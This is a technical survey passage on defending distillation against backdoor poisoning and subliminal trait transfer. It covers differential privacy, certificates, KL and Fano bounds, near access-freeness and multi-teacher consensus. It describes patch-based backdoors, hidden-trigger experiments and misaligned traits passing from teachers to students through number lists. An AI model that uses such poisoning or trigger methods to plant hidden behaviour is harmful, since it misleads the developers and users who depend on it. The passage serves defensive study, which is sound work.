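Security researchers call training data poisoned if someone has altered it to change the resulting model. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) recounts early work on using differential privacy against poisoning. In 2019, Ma, Zhu and Hsu considered an attacker who tries to minimize a positive loss, such as the model's error measured against a false answer the attacker wants it to give. They proved that under ε-differentially private training, k poisoned examples cannot bring the expected loss below e^(−kε) times its value on clean data. This guarantee puts an upper bound on the attack's success, but it weakens quickly as k grows. At ε = 1, it allows five poisoned examples to reduce the expected loss by more than 99%.

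In 2020, Hong and colleagues noticed that poisoned examples tend to produce larger gradients than clean ones, and that these gradients point in different directions. They used DP-SGD to reduce these differences, which gave some protection against certain attacks but little against backdoors. Jagielski and Oprea then argued that differential privacy is not itself a defence, and that DP-SGD's robustness might come from settings other than the noise.

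Razmi and colleagues tested these claims on MNIST and CIFAR-10. To plant a backdoor, they put a small patch on half the images of one class and relabelled those images as another class. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on 98.1% of patched CIFAR-10 test images, and the model classified 91.24% of clean ones correctly. Adding more noise at a fixed clipping norm reduced both figures. Changing the clipping norm at a fixed noise scale also made a large difference, but the direction depended on the optimiser and learning rate. Clipping is therefore harder to tune than noise without knowing the attack.

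DP-SGD did much better against a smaller attack. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the class, or about 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, DP-SGD at ε = 2 kept the backdoor's success at or below 1%. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than three percentage points, to 88.67%. The researchers trained only the last layers of a network that already recognised images well, which is much easier privately than training from scratch. Adding noise only to the labels worked about as well, with 89.53% accuracy.

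DP-SGD protected strongly against 500 poisoned examples, although the formal limit at that ε covers perhaps two. The formal limit may be very cautious, or the attack may have been far from the worst possible. The attacker used a standard patch and did not adapt it to DP-SGD. The result also may not carry over to number lists. If poisoned images have unusually large gradients, clipping weakens them more than it weakens clean images, but a suspect teacher's lists may have gradients of ordinary size.

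The best defence in these tests was a version of PATE without differential privacy. In PATE, many models each train on a separate part of the data and then vote on the labels for a final model. PATE normally adds noise to the votes to make them differentially private. Razmi and colleagues left out the noise and kept only labels on which a large majority agreed. The protection came from the voting, since each poisoned example can influence only one voter.

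### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no change to a given number of training examples could alter a particular prediction. To get one from differential privacy, a developer trains many models with fresh noise and lets them vote. The guarantee limits how far the winning class's expected share of the votes can fall when k examples change. If it must stay above half, the prediction stands. With two classes and Gaussian differential privacy, the condition is

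Φ⁻¹(p) > kμ,

where p is the winning share. If 99.9% of the models agree and μ = 0.27, which corresponds to ε = 1, the certificate covers 11 examples. It applies only to the vote, so a developer who deploys one of the models cannot rely on it.

*Provable Robustness* certifies DP-SGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against examples that an attacker adds or removes. It uses the full curve of (ε, δ) guarantees and treats each combination of additions and removals separately, which gives a stronger certificate than a single limit for all combinations. It also corrects Liu and colleagues' 2023 certificate, whose group-privacy analysis did not account for larger groups having a larger effect. These certificates depend on both clipping and noise.

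For comparison, the paper uses a voting method that doesn't use differential privacy, with 100 models on CIFAR-10 and up to 200 on MNIST. Each model trains on a separate part of the data, so one changed example can alter only one vote. Even if all the models agree, the vote can withstand at most 49 changed examples with 100 models and 99 with 200.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, cover larger groups by changing the data before training instead of the gradients during training. Each of their models trains on a small random sample, with noise added to the images and sometimes to the labels. On a version of MNIST with only the digits 1 and 7, they certified that more than 45% of test images would be classified correctly even if an attacker changed 2% of the training set (about 260 images). An earlier method, which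 added noise to all the data without sampling, certified nothing useful when the attacker changed more than 0.5% of the training set. They attribute the improvement to sampling, which leaves only a few poisoned images in each model's data.

The result assumes that the attacker moves each image only a short distance. On the full MNIST dataset, doubling the permitted distance removed nearly all the benefit of adding noise to the images. A teacher with a trait can write entirely different numbers from a control teacher. A developer therefore could not assume that the distance between their outputs is short, and only the protection from sampling would still apply.

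*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses no noise or voting. It follows training step by step and calculates a region that contains every set of weights the permitted changes could produce. If the model behaves acceptably everywhere in that region, the certificate holds for the specific model the developer trained, not just on average. The method can fail to certify a safe model, because the calculated region may be much larger than the set of weights that training could reach.

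### Each teacher as one contributor

A developer can also treat everything from one teacher as a single privacy unit. Xie, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, analyse a training method that can do this. It comes from federated learning, in which many users train a shared model without handing over their data. With teachers in place of users, each round would work as follows:

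1. Train a separate copy of the current student on each teacher's data.
2. Clip each copy's total change in weights to a maximum length S.
3. Add up the clipped changes and add noise with standard deviation σS to every coordinate.
4. Divide by the number of teachers, M, and update the student.

Leaving out one teacher changes the sum by at most S, however many lists that teacher wrote. After T rounds, the guarantee for a whole teacher is μ = √T/σ. Keeping μ at 1.36 over 100 rounds requires a σ of about 7.4.

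The noise in each coordinate of the average is σS/M, so it grows as the number of teachers falls. It is about 0.07S with 100 teachers and about 1.5S with five, although no teacher's entire change can be longer than S. The relation a/f applies here too, with a suspect share of 1/M. Suppose the average teacher's change pushes toward a skill with half its permitted length, so that a is 0.5. This value is invented, and it is higher than before because a change that combines many examples should be less erratic than one gradient. The skill's signal-to-noise ratio is then about 68 with 100 teachers, 7 with ten and 1.4 with two.

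Xie and colleagues tested certificates of this kind on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of tweets. More privacy always strengthened the limit on the attacker's success. But a moderate level of privacy worked best for certifying correct predictions, because too much noise made the model inaccurate. The certificates also covered fewer bad contributors when the contributors' data differed more.

The small number of teachers is probably the main obstacle in distillation. A phone company may have millions of users, but a developer rarely has even ten good teachers. Those teachers may also be related. If three of them are versions of the same model and share its trait, the limit has to cover all three, and μ triples. Agreement among several teachers on an answer is useful evidence about their outputs, but it doesn't put a limit on training.

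### When clean data strengthens the effect

Even when the suspect share is small, adding clean data can strengthen its effect instead of diluting it, as Clarke and colleagues' experiment with reward hacking showed. Their full paper, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), reports the same pattern in subliminal learning. A teacher told to answer in German wrote 5,000 number lists, all for a user with the same name. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time if a question mentioned the name, and never otherwise.

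Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. The name and the number task always occur together in the teacher's lists, so the lists don't show which of them goes with German. The trained model tends to associate the trait with the task, which is absent from ordinary questions. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, so the model can only associate the trait with the name. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed all the names, which may be why an earlier study by Schrodi and colleagues found the opposite, that transfer nearly vanished when an unbiased teacher supplied 25% of the data.

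A limit from differential privacy still holds in this case. The surprising comparison is between the 5,000 suspect lists alone and the full mixture, which differ by 100,000 clean lists. Differential privacy compares the mixture with the clean lists alone, which differ only by the 5,000 suspect lists. The definition covers every such pair, whatever the shared data contains, so the limit already accounts for any interaction between the clean and suspect lists. By post-processing, the limit also applies to the model's answers to questions that mention the name, even if the developer doesn't know that the name matters.

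The baseline must be the student trained on clean data, because testing the suspect lists alone doesn't show what the mixture would do. In this experiment, a model trained only on clean lists never answered in German either. If its true rate were 0.1%, a combined μ of 1.36 would keep the rate for a student trained on the mixture at or below about 4%. The suspect lists make up 4.8% of the mixture, so a skill with a = 0.1 would have a ratio of about 2.8. In other runs, about 500 suspect lists among 100,000 clean ones were enough to transfer the trait. With a guarantee covering a group of that size, the same skill would have a ratio of about 27. Clarke and colleagues trained without differential privacy, so none of these limits applied to their students.

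They warn that distillation from several specialised models could produce the same pattern by accident. If only the teacher for medical questions has a trait, medicine could become the trigger, and tests on other subjects would miss the trait. Contributor-level differential privacy would limit the trait even if no one found the trigger. But if no other teacher covers medicine, it would limit the student's medical knowledge just as strictly.

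## What do information-theoretic bounds add?

Group privacy bounds must assume that a student's data and its control's data could differ as much as any two datasets of the same size. In practice, an owl-loving teacher and a neutral one write very similar number lists. Information-theoretic bounds can use this similarity to limit transfer without adding noise in training. The resulting limit covers every trait and training procedure, but the number lists in published experiments appear to exceed it by a wide margin.

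### From the trait to the data to the student

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If someone picks a teacher's favourite animal at random from a list of 50, the entropy of the choice is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. That is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify the animal. The mutual information between two quantities X and Y is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains once Y is known.

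In distillation, the trait affects the data and the data affects the student. If the trait has no other route to the student, the data processing inequality applies:

I(trait; student) ≤ I(trait; data).

The student can't contain more information about the trait than the data does. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) applies the same inequality to human feedback, where people's values influence the training labels only through their judgements. The bound still holds when teacher and student start from the same weights, because those weights don't depend on which animal the teacher is prompted to favor.

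Fano's inequality converts information into a limit on correct guesses. If an observer uses Y to guess which of M options X is, and is wrong with probability e, then

H(X | Y) ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(M − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. With 50 equally likely animals, an observer needs at least 4.6 bits to be right 90% of the time. An observer with only 0.12 bits can be right at most 10% of the time. The student's own answer to "What is your favourite animal?" counts as a guess, so the same limits apply to how often students name their teacher's animal, averaged over the 50 possible teachers.

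To apply the inequality, we need an upper limit on the information in the data. The simplest is the data's capacity, the most information it could hold. A number from 0 to 999 can hold 9.97 bits, which is already more than the 5.6 bits needed to pick an animal. A dataset of 10,000 lists of ten numbers can hold about a million bits, nearly 180,000 times what is needed, so capacity doesn't rule out transfer. A useful limit has to depend on how much the trait changes the teacher's output.

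### Comparing two teachers

KL divergence measures that change. Let P be the distribution of datasets from the teacher with the trait, and Q the distribution of datasets from the control teacher. Training turns these into two distributions of students, P′ and Q′. If the teachers answer the same prompts and write each reply independently, then

D(P′ ‖ Q′) ≤ D(P ‖ Q) = Σ D(Pᵢ ‖ Qᵢ),

where D is the KL divergence and Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the two teachers' distributions for reply i.

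To prove the inequality, we pair each dataset with the student trained on it. The divergence for these pairs is D(P ‖ Q), because training on a given dataset works the same way whichever teacher wrote it. It is also the sum of the divergence between the students and an average divergence between the datasets that could have produced a given student. The second term can't be negative, so the students' divergence is at most D(P ‖ Q). The sum on the right follows from independence. *Differentially Private Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam* (2020) uses the special case in which n identically distributed outputs have n times the divergence of one. The divergence for a single list is also a sum, with one term per token, each averaged over the tokens that the teacher with the trait might have written before it.

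Pinsker's inequality, which *Properties of a Generalized Divergence Related to Tsallis Relative Entropy* (2018) sets out in its general form, converts the divergence into a limit on behaviour. If students of the teacher with the trait show some behaviour with probability p, and controls with probability q, then

|p − q| ≤ √(D/2),

with D in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). To keep the change in every behaviour under 10 percentage points, D can be at most 0.02 nats for the whole dataset. Ten thousand lists of ten numbers contain 100,000 numbers, so the teachers may differ by about 0.0000002 nats per number.

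Pinsker's inequality is strictest for rare behaviours. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) recommends working with the exact KL divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities, which can be much less restrictive when one of them is small. If the control names owls 3% of the time, a limit of 13% allows 0.096 nats in total instead of 0.02, and a limit of 30% allows 0.46. For large divergences, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is better:

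|p − q| ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)).

*On f-Divergences* (2018) finds that it overtakes Pinsker's above 1.594 nats. By then, either one permits a change of about 89 percentage points.

### How far apart real teachers are

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* reports measurements that allow a rough comparison. The researchers prompted a Qwen model to love owls and collected 40,000 of its number lists. For each list, they took the log-probability under the owl prompt and subtracted the average log-probability under prompts for cats, dogs, tigers and whales. They proved that the expected difference equals the average KL divergence between the owl-prompted model and the same model under the other four prompts. It came to about 0.006 nats per token.

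At about 38 tokens per list, that is roughly 0.23 nats per list and 2,300 nats for 10,000 lists, more than 100,000 times the permitted 0.02. For a malicious teacher compared with four safety-minded ones, the figure was 0.092 nats per token, or about 3.6 per list. These totals are approximate because the reference teachers had traits of their own and the researchers had filtered the lists. But the limit would help only if a neutral teacher were far closer to the owl teacher than the four reference teachers were.

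At 0.23 nats per list, one owl list could in principle change a behaviour's probability by up to 34 percentage points, five lists by up to 75, and ten by up to 95. But when the same researchers trained students on up to 10,000 owl lists, the students mentioned owls in only 15.4% of their answers on average, compared with 1.1% for the base model.

The gap is so large because the inequality must hold even for the best possible use of the data. Someone who knew both teachers' exact probabilities could add up the log-ratios of the lists to see which teacher was more likely to have written them. By a normal approximation, about eight lists would be enough to make the guess "owl teacher" 67 percentage points more likely when the owl teacher wrote them than when the other teacher did. A training procedure that ran this test and then installed the matching preference would come fairly close to the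 limit. Gradient descent on the next token isn't designed to detect the trait and uses the evidence much less efficiently, but the proof can't use that inefficiency to tighten the bound.

### What a developer would have to know

The calculation requires a reference teacher without the trait. This is easy to arrange in an experiment. Li and colleagues, for example, generated about 15,000 lists with an animal prompt and 14,770 without it. A developer who receives a fine-tuned model with an unknown history has no trait-free version to compare it with. Using an older model as the reference raises the same problem as in distribution privacy, because the two models also differ in skill.

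The developer also needs the probability that each teacher assigned to each token, which the text alone doesn't provide. The divergence is infinite if the teacher writes anything to which the reference assigns zero probability. This can happen when software discards unlikely tokens before sampling. Averaging over sampled lists also gives only an estimate, which could be too low if the sample misses rare lists with very large log-ratios.

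Li and colleagues trained on at most 10,000 of the lists they generated. The inequality still holds after this kind of filtering if the selection rule works the same way for both teachers, because selection is another processing step. The sum must then include every list the teacher generated, since the choice of which to keep can carry information. A developer could instead enforce a divergence limit while the teacher generates the lists, which avoids having to measure the divergence afterwards.

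### Combining similarity with differential privacy

The group privacy calculation treated all 10,000 replies as different. If the teachers are similar, we can draw their replies in pairs, one from each teacher, so that the two match as often as possible. *Differentially Private Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam* states that the share of pairs that still differ equals the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two teachers assign to any set of replies. By Pinsker's inequality, this share is at most about 34% for the owl lists. We then need to apply group privacy to only about 3,400 replacements instead of 10,000. In the earlier example, this raises the ε needed to keep the trait under 30% from 0.00023 to about 0.0007, which is still far too small for useful training.

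*Optimal Best Arm Identification under Differential Privacy* (2025) derives a related limit on the divergence between a private procedure's results. Each example contributes at most the smaller of its KL divergence and ε times its total variation distance, and combining the two can give a lower limit. At ε = 0.1, an owl list contributes at most 0.034 nats instead of 0.23, so the total falls from 2,300 nats to 340. The total would have to fall to 0.02 nats to meet the threshold from Pinsker's inequality.

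A guarantee for single lists may not make the two teachers much harder to tell apart. In *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses*, Canonne, Kamath and colleagues (2018) determined, up to constant factors, how many samples a private test needs to tell two sources apart. Their best test caps each sample's log-ratio and adds a little randomness. If no log-ratio exceeds ε, the cap changes nothing, and the private test needs about as many samples as an ordinary one. In the owl data, the middle half of the lists have log-ratios between about −0.15 and 0.57 nats, although a few are much higher. At ε = 1, the cap would therefore leave most lists' log-ratios unchanged.

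### Information that the student cannot use

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, measured both information and transfer in a small network, using a version of Cloud and colleagues' digit experiment. On real test images, the teacher's three spare outputs carried 1.89 of a possible 3.32 bits about which digit was shown. By Fano's inequality, someone with only these outputs could name the digit correctly at most 78.5% of the time. The students named it correctly 54.3% of the time.

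They then kept the information nearly constant and changed the relationship between the two networks. In one test, they trained the teacher with a higher learning rate, which moved its weights farther from the shared starting point. The teacher still recognised 94.8% of digits and its spare outputs still carried 1.79 bits, but the student's accuracy fell to 10.4%, about chance.

In another test, the student learned from the average of several teachers' spare outputs. Only the first teacher shared the student's starting weights. Single-teacher accuracy is higher than 54.3% here because these runs used different random seeds.

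| Teachers averaged | Information about the digit (bits) | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 | 64.3% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 34.8% |
| 3 | 1.95 | 24.3% |
| 5 | 1.84 | 19.8% |

Similarity between the networks' internal representations predicted transfer much better than information did. When Chauhan and Shah gradually separated the two starting points, it had a correlation of 0.98 with the student's accuracy. Freezing the student's first layer during training reduced accuracy from 42.3% to 15.2%, while freezing the output layer reduced it only to 38.2%. They conclude that the student succeeds by adjusting its first layer until its internal representations line up with the teacher's, which works only if the two networks still have similar output layers.

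The 78.5% figure is not a strict ceiling for the student. At test time, the student receives the image itself, which contains far more information about the digit than three numbers do. It has also trained on the teacher's outputs for hundreds of thousands of noise images, which together may reveal much more about the teacher than its outputs for one digit. A strict limit would account for the information about the teacher in all of that training data. The estimate of 1.89 bits also has an uncertainty of 10–20%, and a value 20% lower would give a ceiling of about 70%. Still, the experiment shows that students can fail even when the teacher's outputs remain informative, so measuring information alone is a poor way to predict transfer.

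Language models give similar results. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* compares several ways of predicting which preferences a student will pick up. One is the mutual information between whether the teacher has a trait and the first number it writes, grouping together all but the ten numbers that most strongly evoke a given answer. Across 12 settings, its correlation with actual transfer ranged from −0.13 to 0.44. Another method adds the teacher's activation vector to the base model and measures which answers become more likely. Its correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.81. The mutual information measure uses only the first number in each list, so an estimate based on more of the list might predict transfer better.

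The log-ratios behind the KL divergence also predict transfer to some extent, depending on the model. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* reports an experiment that sorted a malicious teacher's lists into six groups of 10,000 by log-ratio per token. From the highest group to the lowest, Qwen students gave misaligned answers 36%, 41%, 33%, 13%, 16% and 0% of the time. For Llama students, no group produced more than about 5%, and the order was irregular. The highest-scoring owl lists from a teacher in a different model family usually had a higher average score under the student's own starting model than those from a teacher in the student's family, but they always transferred less of the preference.

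### What differential privacy implies about information

*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) treats DP-SGD as a limit on the information a trained model reveals about one record to someone who already knows all the others. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (2016) relates the definition of differential privacy to this kind of information. If the records share a trait, the other records already reveal it, so this information can be close to zero even if the student has fully acquired the trait.

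Differential privacy also limits the information a model can hold about its training dataset as a whole. If the examples are independent and δ = 0, the mutual information between the model and its n training examples is at most ½ε²n nats, a result recounted in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023). For 10,000 lists at ε = 0.1, this is at most 50 nats, or about 72 bits.

Max-information is a stricter measure because it limits the probability of every event, not just an average. If the max-information is k nats with tolerance β, the probability of any event when a model is paired with its own training set is at most e^k times its probability when the model is paired with a fresh dataset from the same source, plus β. Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, prove explicit limits on max-information for (ε, δ) guarantees, for Rényi guarantees,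 and for DP-SGD that goes through independent examples once in fixed batches. For an (ε, δ) guarantee, they show that no finite limit is possible if β is less than nδ, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and δ = 10⁻⁵, β must be at least 10%.

In their bound for DP-SGD, the main term for T batches of m examples is usually

Tm/σ² = n/σ²,

where n is the number of examples and σ the noise scale. For one pass through 10,000 lists in batches of 66 at σ = 1, the main term is about 10,000 nats, and the full formula gives about 12,000 at β = 1%. The totals that Lampert and colleagues computed for image classifiers were much lower, from 342 to 1,381 nats.

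These totals are useful for proving that a model will do about as well on new images as on its training images. The proof divides the total by the number of training examples. A network with 13 million weights had a total of 757 nats, or about 0.015 for each of its 50,000 training images. It misclassified 78.2% of the training images, and Lampert and colleagues could guarantee an error rate of at most 84.8% on new ones.

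Specifying one of 50 animals takes 5.6 bits regardless of the dataset's size, so for a trait, the total information allowed matters. Even 342 nats is 493 bits, enough for 87 separate choices among 50 animals. Any limit that allows a fixed amount of information per example, however small, will eventually allow more than 5.6 bits in total as the developer adds data.

A smaller total would not solve the problem either, because the mismatched pairs use fresh data from the same teacher. If that teacher has a preference for cats, both datasets carry it. Max-information here measures how much a student depends on the particular lists the teacher happened to generate, not on which teacher generated them. The invented procedure that counted lists starting with an odd number would install the trait almost every time, so almost nothing about the particular lists could be learned from the resulting student.

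To include the trait, we have to treat the choice of teacher as random too. The lists are then no longer independent, since evidence in one list that the teacher loves cats changes what we should expect from the others. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) explains that an (ε, δ) guarantee alone can't provide a comparable limit for dependent data. It relies on a construction from *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011), which shows that such a guarantee doesn't effectively limit mutual information, even when ε approaches zero and δ is exponentially small. If δ = 0, mutual information is at most εn nats for any data, or 1,000 nats for 10,000 lists at ε = 0.1.

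Gaussian noise gives a different limit that also holds for dependent data. A result in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* implies that a procedure satisfying μ-GDP through Gaussian noise reveals at most μ²n²/2 nats about its dataset. The earlier run with σ = 1 had μ ≈ 0.37 for replacing one list, so the limit is 6.8 million nats, about ten times what the lists can hold. With 50 equally likely animals, ensuring that students name their teacher's animal no more than 30% of the time requires limiting the total information revealed to 0.83 bits, which means a μ of about 0.00011. Group privacy required a similar μ of 0.00014. The noise needed to reach either value would also hide the teacher's skills.

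## Can the limit be placed on the teacher's outputs instead?

A developer could limit what a teacher can put into the training data instead of adding noise while the student trains. By the post-processing property, a limit on the finished dataset would also cover every student trained on it, whatever the training method. Researchers have built several tools that limit a generator's outputs, mostly to protect personal records or copyrighted works. A developer would have to apply these tools to teachers to limit trait transfer.

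### What differentially private synthetic data protects

The guarantee for "differentially private synthetic data" limits the influence of the records that the generator learned from or received in its prompts, but not that of the generator's own traits.

*Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses Google's language model Gemma to imitate sensitive texts. Each text goes into its own prompt, with a request for something similar. Gemma processes a batch of these prompts in parallel and, for each prompt, scores every possible next token. The method clips the scores to a fixed range and averages them over the batch, so no single prompt can move the average far. It then samples one token from the result, adds it to the reply and repeats the process.

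A limit on traits needs a different comparison:

| Purpose of the limit | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting records | Gemma imitates all the sensitive texts | The same Gemma imitates all of them but one |
| Limiting a trait | A cat-loving teacher answers the prompts | The control teacher answers the same prompts |

If Gemma had a preference for cats, it would have it in both cases of the first row. A generator that did not use the sensitive texts at all would have a perfect guarantee, ε = 0, and could still pass on its trait through 10,000 number lists. Amin and colleagues also run Gemma on a prompt that contains no sensitive text, and take the next token from that run whenever its prediction is close enough to the one made with sensitive text. These tokens do not increase ε and can make up 80% of highly structured data, but Gemma's traits affect them as much as any other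 tokens.

This confusion is even more likely when the method itself involves a teacher and a student. In *Privacy-Preserving Model Transcription with Differentially Private Synthetic Distillation*, Liu, Ge and colleagues (2026) train a student on invented images with noisy labels from a teacher, to protect the teacher's private training data. One version sometimes replaces the teacher's label with a random one. In its simplest form, with ten classes and ε = 1, the student receives the teacher's label 23% of the time and each other label 8.5% of the time. This hides something about the teacher, but the ε of 1 covers only one label. Switching to a different teacher could change every label, so the total ε for 10,000 labels could reach 10,000.

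Synthetic data without a stated guarantee may not even protect records. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, argue that a privacy claim needs evidence and a stated threat, and that data isn't private just because it is synthetic. They list seven commercial tools and credit only one with a quantifiable differential privacy guarantee.

### Private prediction with several teachers

Private prediction limits what a model's answers reveal and leaves the model itself unprotected. Many versions combine several predictions so that none has much influence on any one token. Amin and colleagues combine predictions from one model with different prompts. Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, combine separately fine-tuned models, which is closer to what a limit on teachers requires. Their method has four steps:

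1. Split the private data into N parts and fine-tune a copy of a public model on each part.
2. For each new token, select every fine-tuned model with a fixed probability.
3. Mix each selected model's probabilities with the public model's. The fine-tuned model gets as much weight as possible within a set distance from the public model.
4. Average the mixtures and sample the token from the average.

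Neighbouring datasets differ in one whole part, so one fine-tuned model is present with one dataset and absent with the other. If the N models were N teachers, the guarantee would cover everything that one teacher contributed to the text. The usual limit on a student's trait would then apply, measured against a student trained only on text from the other teachers.

Flemings and colleagues used 80 fine-tuned copies of the small language model GPT-2 and guaranteed ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for 1,024 predicted tokens. On Wikipedia articles, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 38.6 for the public model, 32.0 for their method and 25.1 for ordinary fine-tuning, so their method kept about half of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning.

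However, 1,024 tokens amount to only about 27 number lists, and ε = 8 is a weak guarantee. To cover 10,000 lists with the same total guarantee, the limit on divergence per token would have to be about 370 times smaller. When a teacher's weight in the mixture is small, the divergence grows with the square of that weight, so each teacher's weight would have to fall by a factor of about 19.

Amin and colleagues were able to generate between 2,500 and 200,000 examples because they used each batch of prompts to generate separate examples, so a prompt could affect only the examples from its own batch. A teacher normally contributes to the whole dataset. To get the same benefit, the developer would need a separate group of teachers for each small part of the dataset.

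### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, introduced near access-freeness to limit copying. A generative model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every protected work C,

Δ(p(·|x) ‖ safe_C(·|x)) ≤ k,

where safe_C is a model trained without access to C, and Δ is a divergence measured in bits. If Δ is the largest log-ratio for any output, then every set E of outputs satisfies

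p(E|x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(E|x).

Such a model can be built by splitting the training data into two parts, with each protected work in only one of them, and training a model on each part. For any protected work, one of the two models was therefore trained without it. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the total is 1. Before rescaling, the total is 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two models, so k is at most −log₂(1 − TV). If each model recites a different memorised text half the time and the two otherwise behave identically, the combined model recites neither text and k is at most 1 bit.

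A developer can also use two teachers in place of the two models, as long as at least one teacher lacks the trait. For each reply, the combined text is within k bits of what the trait-free teacher would have written, and the developer doesn't need to know which teacher that is. If up to m teachers might have the trait, m + 1 teachers are enough.

Some of the trait's signal still gets through. In the earlier example, the cat-loving teacher starts 55% of its lists with an odd number, and the control starts 50% that way. The smaller probabilities are 50% for an odd start and 45% for an even one, which rescale to 52.6% and 47.4%. About half of the shift remains because the rule removes the cat-loving teacher's increase in odd starts but keeps its decrease in even ones. Although k is only 0.07 bits per list, 10,000 lists would contain about 260 extra odd starts, five times the typical random variation.

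*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that near access-freeness can fail under repeated use. For any k above zero, there is a model whose every answer is within k bits of random coin tosses, yet a user who asks enough questions can reconstruct its entire training dataset with probability above 99%. This weakness matters more for distillation, which uses thousands of answers, than for someone who asks a model one question.

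Cohen shows that the rule of taking the smaller probability can also fail on a single prompt. Suppose one model always recites a certain text when given a prompt, and the other does so with probability one in a million. No other output has a positive probability under both models, so rescaling raises this text's probability to 100%. The theorem of Vyas and colleagues still holds, because it allows a k of about 20 bits for this prompt.

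Cohen also proves that differentially private training protects careful users from accidental copying, as long as at most one training item derives from each protected work. A trait that affects every list violates the equivalent condition.

### Multi-teacher consensus

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, test agreement between teachers as a defence against subliminal learning. They assume that datasets collected separately for the same task teach the same skill but have different side effects. Their method works as follows:

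1. Fine-tune a separate teacher on each dataset, always starting from the same base model.
2. Collect the prompts from all the datasets and write new replies to them. For each token, every teacher sees the same prompt and the same reply so far, and a consensus rule combines their probabilities.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the new replies.

Let πᵢ(v) be the probability that teacher i gives to token v, and π₀(v) the base model's probability. Minimum aggregation gives each token the score

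s(v) = minᵢ πᵢ(v)

and rescales the scores to add up to 1. This is the rule of Vyas and colleagues applied to single tokens. Base-relative aggregation looks at the changes from the base model, Δᵢ(v) = πᵢ(v) − π₀(v), and uses the score

- π₀(v) + minᵢ Δᵢ(v) if every teacher raises the token's probability,
- π₀(v) + maxᵢ Δᵢ(v) if every teacher lowers it,
- π₀(v) otherwise.

It keeps the smallest change that all the teachers support and returns to the base model where they disagree. With two teachers, the score is the middle one of three probabilities: the base model's and the two teachers'. Narang and colleagues illustrate the difference with three tokens, whose probabilities appear here in a fixed order:

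| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10%, 30%, 60% | 10%, 30%, 60% |
| Teacher A | 50%, 50%, 0% | 5%, 92%, 3% |
| Teacher B | 38%, 0%, 62% | 15%, 5%, 80% |
| Minimum | 100%, 0%, 0% | 38%, 38%, 23% |
| Base-relative | 30%, 23%, 47% | 10%, 30%, 60% |

In the first example, the first token is the only one that both teachers raise. Minimum aggregation makes it certain, while base-relative aggregation leaves some probability on tokens the teachers disagree about. If the first token belongs to a useful skill, minimum aggregation does better. In the second example, the teachers disagree about the direction of every change. Base-relative aggregation restores the base model exactly, but minimum aggregation leaves the second token, which teacher A strongly favours, tied for most likely.

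Base-relative aggregation also handles the odd-number example better. If the base model and the control teacher both start 50% of their lists with an odd number, the result is 50%, and the cat-loving teacher's shift disappears. If the control teacher had moved to 51% during its own fine-tuning, the result would be 51%. Before rescaling, the formula keeps each token's score at least as close to the base model's probability as the trait-free teacher's probability is. But the teacher with the trait can still affect which of the trait-free teacher's changes survive, so the new text may carry information about the trait.

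#### The joke and animal experiments

To test the method on subliminal learning, Narang and colleagues built two datasets. Both contained answers ending with a line that starts "Joke:", the behaviour they wanted to keep. Each also contained number sequences that the base model wrote under a hidden instruction to love pandas in one dataset and eagles in the other. They trained one teacher on each dataset, used base-relative aggregation to write 4,416 new replies, and trained a student on all of them.

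| | Answers with the joke marker | Answers naming pandas | Answers naming eagles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 4.6% | 19.8% |
| Combined teachers | 88.3% | 4.3% | 21.4% |
| Final student | 86.2% | 5.2% | 19.6% |

The student learned the joke habit but named the animals about as often as the base model did. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single student, and a matched control student trained on jokes and neutral number sequences would have been a better baseline than the base model.

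They also tested the consensus rule without fine-tuning, on models that differed only in their system prompts. On GPT-3.5, the prompts raised the rate of naming the target animals by 64 to 75 percentage points, and base-relative aggregation reduced this increase to 2.3 points. On Kimi K2.6, a more recent model, the increase fell from 34–41 points to 1.5.

#### Losing the wanted behaviour

Requiring every teacher to agree can also remove a useful skill. In a related test with four teachers, Narang and colleagues deleted the jokes from one teacher's training data. Minimum aggregation then produced no joke markers in 128 answers. When they required only three of the four teachers to support a token, 104 answers had a joke marker.

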